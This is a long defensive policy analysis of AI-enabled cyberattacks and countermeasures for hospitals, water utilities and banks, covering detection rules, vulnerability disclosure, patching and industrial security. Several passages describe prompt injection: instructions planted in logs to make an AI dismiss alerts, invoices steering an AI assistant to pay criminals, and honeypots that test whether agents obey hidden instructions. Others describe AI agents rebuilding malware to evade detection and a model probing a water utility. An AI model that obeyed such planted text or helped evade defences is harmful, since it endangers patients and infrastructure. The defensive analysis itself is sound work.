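When the team took away the threat reports, the five best models lost between 0.08 and 0.15 points. Most of that loss was credit for finding the right report, which they could no longer earn. The quality of their rules fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chakraborty and colleagues still call the reports essential. Rule quality may have fallen so little because each task already described the behaviour to detect, which a hospital analyst would normally have to work out from a report.

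### The base-rate problem

A rule can do well in all of these tests and still be useless in a hospital, because almost everything in a hospital's logs is harmless. Suppose the logs contain 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A rule that flags 90% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones produces 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

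| Version of the rule | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Catches every malicious event | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Misfires a tenth as often | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Requires a second sign of intrusion | about 7 | about 10 | 42% |

Requiring a second sign of an attack greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, while catching more attacks barely increases it. At the clinic, the intruder listed the accounts and then tried one password on 40 machines within minutes. The last row assumes that the hospital raises an alert only when it sees both signs. It also assumes that the second sign accompanies 80% of the malicious events the rule catches but only 0.1% of its false alarms. The stricter rule misses two more malicious events a day. This matters little if all ten malicious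 events belong to one intrusion, because a single alert can expose it, but much more if they are ten separate intrusions.

Many security teams already have more alerts than they can read. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cite a study in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. If the hospital's team read a random third of its alerts, it would see only 30% of malicious events, even with a rule that catches 90% of them.

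Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort alerts. In controlled tests, AI help made analysts 45% to 61% faster, and in some settings experimental agents roughly halved the number of alerts people had to review. But halving 10,000 false alerts still leaves 5,000 to review. An intruder could also target the AI itself by planting instructions in the logs to dismiss an alert.

### Why rules age faster when attackers use AI

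Even a well-tuned rule stops working if attackers change the features it matches. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its tools. When a product detected one, the agents rebuilt it and kept changing it until it went undetected.

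Suppose security companies need two days to recognise each new version of a tool, and attackers then need 14 days to rebuild it by hand. The tool goes unrecognised for 2 days in every 16, or 12.5% of the time. If AI agents can rebuild it in an hour, it goes unrecognised for 48 hours in every 49, or 98%. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round detections faster than defenders can produce them.

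This calculation applies to rules that recognise a particular file. The analyst's rule about listing accounts should last longer, because an intruder with rebuilt malware often still needs to know which accounts exist. But he can find out with a program other than net.exe, so a rule that watches for unusual requests at the central account server would last longer still. It also helps if only one hospital uses a rule, because attackers can't test their tools against it in advance, as they can with a product that anyone can buy.

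GTG-20006 also designed some of its malware to stop victims' security software from receiving new rules. The hospital can detect similar attacks by raising an alert whenever a computer's security software stops receiving them.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their behaviour as well as their code, and to keep their activity below the level that triggers monitoring software. If they are right, detection rules based on behaviour will also become outdated faster. But they acknowledge that research on how attacking agents behave has barely begun.

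### Proposals for detecting AI agents

Because no single method is likely to catch such agents, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose "detection-in-depth", which combines several partial methods. They base this on modelling in which small improvements in detection greatly reduce attackers' chances. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time, and each failure carries a 10% risk that defenders notice and remove the attacker for good. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds 53% of the time. If the risk per failure rises to 20%, the attacker's success rate falls to 36%. Better detection helps only if someone reads the alert and acts on it, so the team favours signals that produce few false alarms.

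A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake server, file or password that no legitimate user has any reason to touch, so it produces very few false alarms. A hospital could leave a false administrator password on a file server and raise an alert whenever anyone tries it. Decoys can also help identify whether an attacker is an AI agent. Palisade Research set up a decoy server with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person would not. It also measured whether replies came too fast for a human. By early 2026 the server had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen of them looked like AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of those. These numbers may understate the threat, because the server attracted mostly opportunistic scanning and the tests could detect only fully autonomous agents.

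Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that decoys cost from a few thousand dollars for a simple ready-made one to tens of millions for a large organisation's network. The main untested assumption is that capable agents will fall for them. In one study, all 120 professional testers interacted with decoys, even when researchers had warned them. Agents may be harder to fool, because a developer who works out how to recognise a decoy can build the check into software that thousands of attackers use.

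The second proposal is to give legitimate agents identifiers, which are digital credentials that name the agent, the organisation responsible for it and the tasks it may perform. Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent that the hospital uses to submit insurance claims. If the agent starts requesting patients' old records, the insurer can see that the agent doesn't have permission, block it and call the hospital. AI providers would have to issue the identifiers, a trusted registry would have to track them, and hospitals and insurers would need software to read and log them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this to require "potentially significant investment", and suggest legal requirements or subsidies, starting with health care and finance.

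An agent that an attacker runs on his own model will usually carry no identifier, so a missing identifier could be a warning sign. The sign is stronger when more legitimate agents have identifiers. If 30% of legitimate agents have one and no malicious agent does, a missing identifier multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by only 1.4. If 99% do, it multiplies the odds by 100. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think an identifier system would bring benefits once a plurality of agents carry identifiers. That is plausible for tracing a hijacked agent but optimistic for spotting an agent the attacker runs himself. Agents that work through an ordinary web browser may also be impossible to tell from people.

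A common alert standard would address the uneven quality of AI companies' threat reports. In its report on GTG-1002, for example, Anthropic attributed 80–90% of the work to AI but did not explain how it measured that share. Under the standard, companies would name the exact model version in each alert, describe the software around the model and how the attackers got past its safeguards, and give techniques priority over network addresses and file fingerprints. They would have to publish the alerts quickly and in a machine-readable format. However, attackers could read the alerts too, and a description of how someone evaded the safeguards might help others do the same. Nobody knows whether companies would adopt the standard.

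The last proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI developers and cloud companies around the world would pool signs of malicious agents. It could expose an attacker who divides requests among several providers. It is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of those it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. These figures don't show how many scams it prevented. Signs of malicious agents may also be harder to share than the address of a scam website, which anyone can block, because the evidence against an agent may be a long series of harmless-looking requests mixed with private conversations.

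Governments could pay for the exchange, or members could pay fees, as most do at the Global Signal Exchange. Fees would make the exchange less dependent on public budgets but could shut out small hospitals, which have the fewest other ways to learn about an attack.

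## From vulnerabilities found by AI to patches and disclosure

Shared warnings help a hospital notice an attack, but a patch can stop the attack from working there. Some capability tests lead directly to patches because the model finds a real flaw in software that people use. Such a result needs hardly any translation into guidance, since the tester already knows the product, version and faulty code, and the software's maker can act on that.

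Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw of this kind in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs in billions of devices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model also built an attack, which would let someone forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. A flaw like this goes through six steps before users are safe:

1. Candidate: the model reports something that looks like a flaw.
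2. Confirmation: a person reproduces it, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has fixed it already.
3. Private report: the finder tells the software's maker and gives it time to respond. This is coordinated vulnerability disclosure.
4. Patch: the maker, or the volunteers who maintain an open-source project, write and release a fix.
5. Public notice: an advisory describes the flaw, usually with a CVE number, a standard identifier that everyone can refer to.
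6. Installation: users update their systems.

The wolfSSL flaw, CVE-2026-5194, has a patch. But a hospital may own infusion pumps that contain the old version of the library, and it cannot update them itself. The pumps' manufacturer first has to build the new version into its firmware.

### Where the findings pile up

Anthropic scans open-source software with its Claude models and publishes a running count. On the dashboard of Anthropic (2026), the figures for 2 November were:

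| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Installed by users | not counted |

The longest queue was for confirmation, because the six firms that check findings by hand had reviewed only one candidate in six. Reporting was also slow. Anthropic had not sent about 4,100 of the confirmed findings to any maintainer, although some of them duplicate known flaws. Of the findings it did report, 1,862 had been through a firm's review and the other 3,225 had not.

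Maintainers are the next constraint. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by May. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include finished patches, so it is a poor guide to how long the remaining reports will wait.

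Companies patch their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer at another organisation to do it. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

The last two steps are easy to overlook. Some maintainers release a patch without an advisory, so a hospital that watches only for advisories won't learn that an ordinary-looking update fixes a vulnerability. Anthropic does not know how many users have installed the 629 patches.

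### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on any one of most partners could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged the project with a programme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

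In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, up from 22 found with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's case is close to ideal for the hospital, because Mozilla controls the code and Firefox normally updates itself. Most partners published totals and general impressions. More detail would have helped attackers while users were still waiting for patches.

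VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, criticized the project in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published this year. Attackers were known to have used only two of the flaws. News coverage, such as Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), focused on the 217 fixes out of nearly 38,000 findings.

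That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers had never seen most of those findings. Anthropic's dashboard shows that 12% of the flaws the company reported have been patched. But the 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of findings and does not match the 629 on the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar mismatch in September, 202 against 421.

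The two exploited flaws are also weak evidence, because attackers use only a small percentage of published flaws, and a timely patch prevents the attack that would have shown a flaw was dangerous.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for one of the company's own findings, so the rise is evidence of untidy records. VulnCheck instead takes it as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Garrity's finding that someone had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of this.

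Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer who sorted reports by Claude's labels would treat nearly all of them as urgent.

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed vulnerability reports directly to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the shortage of human reviewers as the reason. Maintainers check the reports themselves, so the reports don't have to wait for review before they are sent. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The maintainers of the download program curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity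 flaws and had yet to judge nine.

VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but the two figures cover different things. The 94.2% applies only to findings that outside firms checked, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it has few real flaws left to find and a larger share of reports will be false.

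In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was important. It also doesn't prove the date, which comes from Anthropic's records, unless somebody kept an old copy of the ledger.

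### A clear jump in exploitation, a less clear one in discovery

If Mythos Preview found flaws that no other model could, defenders without access to it would be at a serious disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploitation than the trend since early 2025 predicted. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

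Discovery was harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of published high and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. By June it had reached about 1,300, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026). But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. More searching would also find more flaws, so the rise doesn't show how much better the model is at finding them.

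Epoch AI gives two reasons to suspect that older models could have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview also found a single low-severity flaw in curl, where the maintainers had already used other AI scanners. The first reason is weaker, since recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it among a million lines. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

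This gives the hospital's software suppliers a reason to start scanning their code with whatever model they can get. The jump in exploitation ability affects the hospital itself, because attackers with such a model will need less time to turn a published flaw into an attack.

### Two British trials

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a pilot in which teams from nine British government organisations met weekly for a month and used AI models to scan code that the government had already made public. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 of model use, or about £32 each. The worst included ways to bypass a login or run code on a government system. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

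The teams built their own tools. One team ran each code repository through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and then had a person check every line. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had the model investigate the results for weaknesses that combine into a longer attack. The Centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing" and that the design of such a process matters more than the choice of model.

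The £32 excludes staff time, and some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and under control. AISI's smaller trial gives a better idea of where the staff time goes. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its engineers spent two weeks attacking a separate copy of their own cloud research platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three methods:

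| Method | Human effort to start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the source code | Lowest | Most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or impossible to exploit |
| A model attacks the running system on its own | Higher | Found a way to reach other users' data |
| A researcher directs the model and approves each action | Highest | Found the same underlying weakness |

Reading the source code seemed the cheapest approach, but it took the most human time because only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered. The route to other users' data required five separate steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole exercise used under £1,000 of model time.

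AISI also checked what its defences detected, which it could not do on its cyber ranges at the time. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

Suppose a supplier of patient-record software scans its code for £1,000 and gets 300 reports, of which 30 are real. If an engineer who costs £60 an hour needs two hours per report, checking them all costs £36,000. Halving the price of the model would save £500. Filtering out half of the 270 false reports would save £16,200, provided the filter discards no real flaws. The engineers would still have to fix the 30 real flaws.

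### Preparing for the patch wave

All this scanning sends more updates to users. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that built up over decades. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes him as saying that skilled people with AI can now exploit this backlog at scale.

Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* advises organisations to find everything they have connected to the internet and update it first, then work inwards through cloud systems to the machines on their own premises. They should turn on automatic updates where they can, and install patches sooner for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They should also remove systems that no longer receive patches or bring them back into support. This last step is the most expensive for the hospital,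 because it may have to replace an old scanner that works perfectly well apart from its software.

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (June 2026) is more pessimistic and advises organisations to assume that someone will get in, because attackers may use flaws that nobody else knows about, or new ones before a patch can be installed. It therefore recommends monitoring and incident response alongside patching. It also advises taking administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) off the internet where possible.

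Organisations that scan their own code are also warned to keep the AI in a test environment with minimal permissions and, before starting, to set up a process for filtering out false positives. For open-source components, New Zealand recommends a software bill of materials, which lists the parts inside a product. If the hospital had one for each device, it could search for wolfSSL and find the affected pumps in minutes.

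### Which patch comes first

A hospital that can't install every patch at once can use several measures to decide which to install first. The CVSS severity score rates how much damage a flaw could do, from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. CISA and VulnCheck each keep a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. None of these measures accounts for where the hospital runs the software.

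Four invented flaws show how the measures can disagree:

| System | Severity | Predicted exploitation | Known exploited? | On the internet? | Sensible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | 8.1 | 35% | Yes | Yes | First, today |
| Appointments website | 7.5 | 10% | No | Yes | Second |
| Patient-records server | 9.8 | 2% | No | No | Third |
| MRI workstation | 9.1 | 0.5% | No | No | Isolate until the manufacturer approves the patch |

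Ranking by severity alone would put the records server first and the gateway third, even though criminals are already attacking the gateway. NCSC suggests Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the single score with questions about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how the attack would affect the organisation's work. The answers lead to a decision such as patching immediately or waiting for the next regular update.

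AI makes all of these measures less reliable. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, both found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into one serious attack, so a low score no longer justifies ignoring a flaw. Exploitation forecasts are based on past attacks, most of which date from a time when few people had the skill to build one, so the forecasts may now be too low. Lists of known exploited flaws include a flaw only after attackers have used it. The hospital can safely use such a list to move a patch up the queue, but a flaw's absence from the list is a poor reason to delay patching it.

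### How long to keep a flaw secret

Publishing a vulnerability too early gives attackers a flaw with no patch, but waiting too long leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The usual compromise has been to publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first.

From January 2027, Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45. It will also release full technical details only 30 days after a patch. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the 90-day rule assumed two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and the company now sees this happen more often. The deadline for flaws under active attack stays at seven days. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure.

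Suppose a maintainer needs 60 days to write a patch. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw in any month, the risk over those 60 days is about 4%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, the risk becomes 51%, which is a strong reason to hurry. But if the disclosure deadline falls to 30 days and the maintainer still needs 60, every attacker can read about an unpatched flaw for a month. The shorter deadline helps only if it speeds up the patch or lets users protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the affected feature.

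Anthropic includes a proposed fix with its reports where it can, to help maintainers patch faster. Still, some serious flaws remain unpublished past its existing 90-day deadline, and their maintainers are getting another 30 days. The extension is probably good for users, but it suggests that the new deadlines will slip too.

Attackers can study even a perfectly timed patch to learn what it fixed, and may then exploit the flaw before users install the patch. FORGE's agents already do this kind of analysis cheaply for many published flaws. Maintainers can't prevent it by keeping quiet about an open-source fix, because the changed code is public.

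Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has permission to test it. Much of a hospital's equipment runs closed-source software, so this process covers flaws in that equipment only if the manufacturer looks for them or invites someone else to.

### A weakness without a patch

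Disclosure is hardest when the flaw is in mathematics that the whole internet relies on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to NIST's post-quantum standards. These standards are meant to withstand future quantum computers and use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses.

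Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called for a faster switch, and eight large technology companies had backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their migrations in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on today, and no single maker can release a fix. Banks, browsers and medical devices all have to change algorithms, which takes years. Naming the algorithm would also create an information hazard,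 the risk that publishing true information helps someone cause harm, because it would tell every other laboratory with a strong model where to look.

Even with the little it has learned, the hospital can list the places where it uses encryption, ask each supplier when post-quantum support will arrive, and refuse to buy equipment that will never have it. It should begin with connections that carry patient records, which may need to stay private for decades. An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and read it once an attack becomes practical, and changing algorithms protects only what the hospital sends afterwards.

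But the hospital cannot tell which of its systems are affected. If the weakness is in a method for signing software, protecting updates to its devices is urgent. If it is in a method for agreeing on secret keys, stored traffic matters most. The hospital also doesn't know whether longer keys would help in the meantime, or whether "no immediate threat" means one year or ten. If it has money to replace only one system early, it has to guess which one.

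The vagueness also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Anthropic had also published separate papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, one of them ML-KEM, which the NSA still plans to use. Anyone who confused these papers with the nonpublic research could have concluded that the recommended replacement was what had been broken. The joint statement says the two are unrelated, but it came three days after the government's call to switch.

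Outside experts can't check the claim either. Even with full details, how much they could check would depend on the type of attack. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that, for the July results, anyone could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered keys, while the AES result needed specialists to examine the argument. The companies could have given a few independent cryptographers controlled access to the details, as some researchers propose for hazardous biological data, and let them say publicly how urgent each kind of replacement is.

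Anthropic's reasoning about software flaws suggests that the secret won't last. In November it argued that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and the December statement notes that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Silence is therefore most justified while it gives organizations time to migrate. A hospital whose supplier won't offer post-quantum support until 2030 benefits little from that time, unless it can replace the equipment sooner or keep its traffic off the public internet.

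## Controls for particular sectors

Banks, water companies and hospitals all own equipment they cannot replace quickly, but the same test result can call for different action in each. Suppose new tests suggest that AI has tripled the monthly chance of an attack through a known flaw, from 1% to 3%, and that a successful attack would cost $2 million. A bank that can patch the affected server overnight for $5,000 should do so that night, because each month of delay costs it about $60,000 in expected damage.

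A water company has the same flaw in the computers that control its pumps. Installing the patch now would mean stopping the treatment works, at a cost of $300,000. If the company waits six months for the next planned shutdown, the expected damage is $334,000, up from $117,000 before AI raised the risk. Stopping the works is therefore cheaper than waiting, unless the company can reduce the risk in the meantime. Suppose it can spend $20,000 to cut those computers off from its other networks, which removes 80% of the monthly risk. Waiting then costs about $91,000, including expected damage, so the company should isolate the computers now and patch them at the shutdown.

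### The Cooling Tower range

In April 2026, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's cyber range with an industrial target. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These failures don't show how well Mythos Preview could attack a power company's industrial systems, because AISI noted that it got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI reported that the newer version completed 3 of 10 attempts, but this result doesn't isolate industrial skill either, because a model has to get through the office part first. The newer version finished 30% of the attempts that reached the industrial part if all ten got that far, or 60% if only five did. This success rate matters most to an operator whose maintenance supplier connects straight to the control network, because an attacker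 who takes over that connection skips the office part.

Two private tests published in October 2026 looked more directly at industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes one by the security company Frenos, which asked ten models to plan attacks. Three produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, and the best downloadable model did so in 36.2%. Frenos tested planning only, and gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would first have to collect. It also withheld the models' names, so a utility cannot tell whether the public can use the strongest three.

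*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models carried out attacks in Booz Allen's isolated laboratory, meeting every objective in eight scenarios and moving physical equipment. They got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

### An intrusion at a water utility

An attacker had already tried something similar on a real utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, covers one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

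The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial systems. It recognised the server's importance without being told about such systems, and noticed that a single password protected it. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

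Dragos concludes that AI mainly made the industrial systems visible to an attacker who had not been looking for them, and that it gave the attacker no new industrial technique. A water company can therefore no longer assume that an ordinary data thief will overlook its pumps.

The case is weaker evidence that separating networks works, because the intruder could reach the linking server from the office network and a password stopped the attack. If the utility had left the factory password in place, the attempt might well have succeeded.

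### Separation, remote access and manual operation

Dragos recommends the SANS Institute's five controls for industrial systems: a response plan, a defensible network layout, monitoring, secure remote access, and patching according to risk. The tests and the Monterrey case help prioritize them.

Separating the control network from other networks comes first, partly because, as Sabin points out, unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial equipment even when an attack fails. Suppose 100 attempts a year reach a plant's control network, 2% succeed, and 5% of the failures knock a controller offline. The plant has about seven incidents a year, only two of them successful attacks. Halving the success rate would prevent about one incident, while halving the number of attempts that reach the network would prevent three or four.

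The company should leave a single, monitored connection between the office and plant networks. If the office only needs readings from the pumps, a one-way gateway can send data out and physically prevent commands from coming back. In Monterrey, the platform linking the two networks offered both monitoring and control through a web page that the office could open.

Network separation also needs testing. AISI's harder Zero Energy range had three separate sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge. Experts had designed and reviewed that network, so a small water company could easily make a similar mistake.

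Remote access was a weak point before AI agents could use it. In December 2025 the Virginia Department of Health's drinking-water office passed on a federal warning that pro-Russian activists were reaching control devices through poorly secured remote-desktop connections (*Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, 2025). A utility can keep such connections closed and open them only for a particular job. With two four-hour jobs a month, a connection would be open for 96 hours a year, about 1% of the time. But four hours is more than enough for an agent that needs 16 minutes, so an operator should also watch the session and be able to end it.

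If an attacker might still get through, the plant needs a written plan and enough trained people to run it without its computers. A treatment works that needs four trained people per eight-hour shift to work the valves needs twelve a day. If only six know how, it can run by hand for about 12 hours, while rebuilding the control system may take a week. Cooling Tower doesn't show how long a recovery takes, so the company has to find out from its own drills.

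### The FBI's December warning

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, covers AI-driven attacks on organisations in several critical sectors since at least October. Some of the attackers used ARTEX, the security-testing agent that Google had warned about in October. The FBI named no victims. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators.

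The FBI published 102 internet addresses that attackers had used, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). It advised organisations to check each address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses to new customers. The activity it lists involves login pages, cloud accounts and personnel software, and it doesn't mention pumps or turbines. The warning therefore applies mainly to a water company's office network, which is where the Monterrey intruder started.

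The FBI's most demanding recommendation is to automate the first response to an attack. Software would cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected computers at once, and staff would review the decision afterwards. Whether that is wise depends on what a false alarm costs. Let *C* be the cost of isolating a healthy computer and *B* the damage that immediate isolation prevents when the alert is real. Automatic isolation pays if the chance that an alert is real exceeds

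*C* / (*C* + *B*).

Suppose wrongly isolating a bank employee's laptop costs $500, and isolating it in time prevents $100,000 of damage. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if more than about 0.5% of alerts are real. For a computer in a water company's control room, the figures might be $50,000 and $200,000, which raises the threshold to 20%. A detection rule whose alerts are real 0.9% of the time is therefore accurate enough for isolating the laptop automatically, but not the control-room computer. A rule that waits for a second sign of intrusion, and is right 42% of the time, is accurate enough for both.

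A plant can often avoid this choice by automatically disconnecting the office network from the control network while leaving the controllers running. But an attacker who learns of this rule could set off the alarm on purpose, so the plant has to be able to work normally with the networks disconnected, which is another reason to rehearse.

### Finance

Banks have less trouble with patching than water companies do, but they depend heavily on shared suppliers. The FBI's earlier alert on ARTEX, from 13 November and reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists finance and healthcare among ten targeted sectors. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 other organisations.

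A regulator has more reason than any single bank to insist on checking a supplier that many banks share. Suppose 200 small banks use one backup company. Each bank has a 1% chance a year of a breach through its own network, and the backup company has a 1% chance a year of a breach that exposes all 200. Each bank faces the same risk from both, but separate breaches would hit ten or more banks in the same year less than once in 10,000 years, while the supplier's breach could expose all of them about once a century.

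A bank can limit the damage by giving each supplier's software only the access its task requires. The December warning calls for replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that have narrow permissions. A backup program might get permission to copy files for one hour each night, but never to change a customer's account. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential works, but they don't help if the attacker controls the supplier's system and can request a new credential every night.

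The FBI also wants a person to give approval before any internal system that reads untrusted material, such as emails or invoices, makes payments or changes records or system settings. Payments matter most for a bank, since an invoice with hidden instructions could otherwise lead an AI assistant to pay a criminal. Approving every small payment would be slow, and an employee would probably stop reading them after the first few hundred. A bank could instead require approval only for new recipients and large sums, and limit the total that the assistant can pay in a day.

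### Healthcare

The second and third actions on the FBI's list matter more for a hospital. A changed allergy record or pump setting can hurt a patient before anyone checks a log. Downtime can also hurt patients. In an April talk reported by the American Hospital Association (2026), the FBI's co-deputy director, Andrew Bailey, described ambulances being diverted and cancer and heart treatment being delayed after ransomware attacks. He said healthcare was the critical sector that cybercriminals targeted most in 2025.

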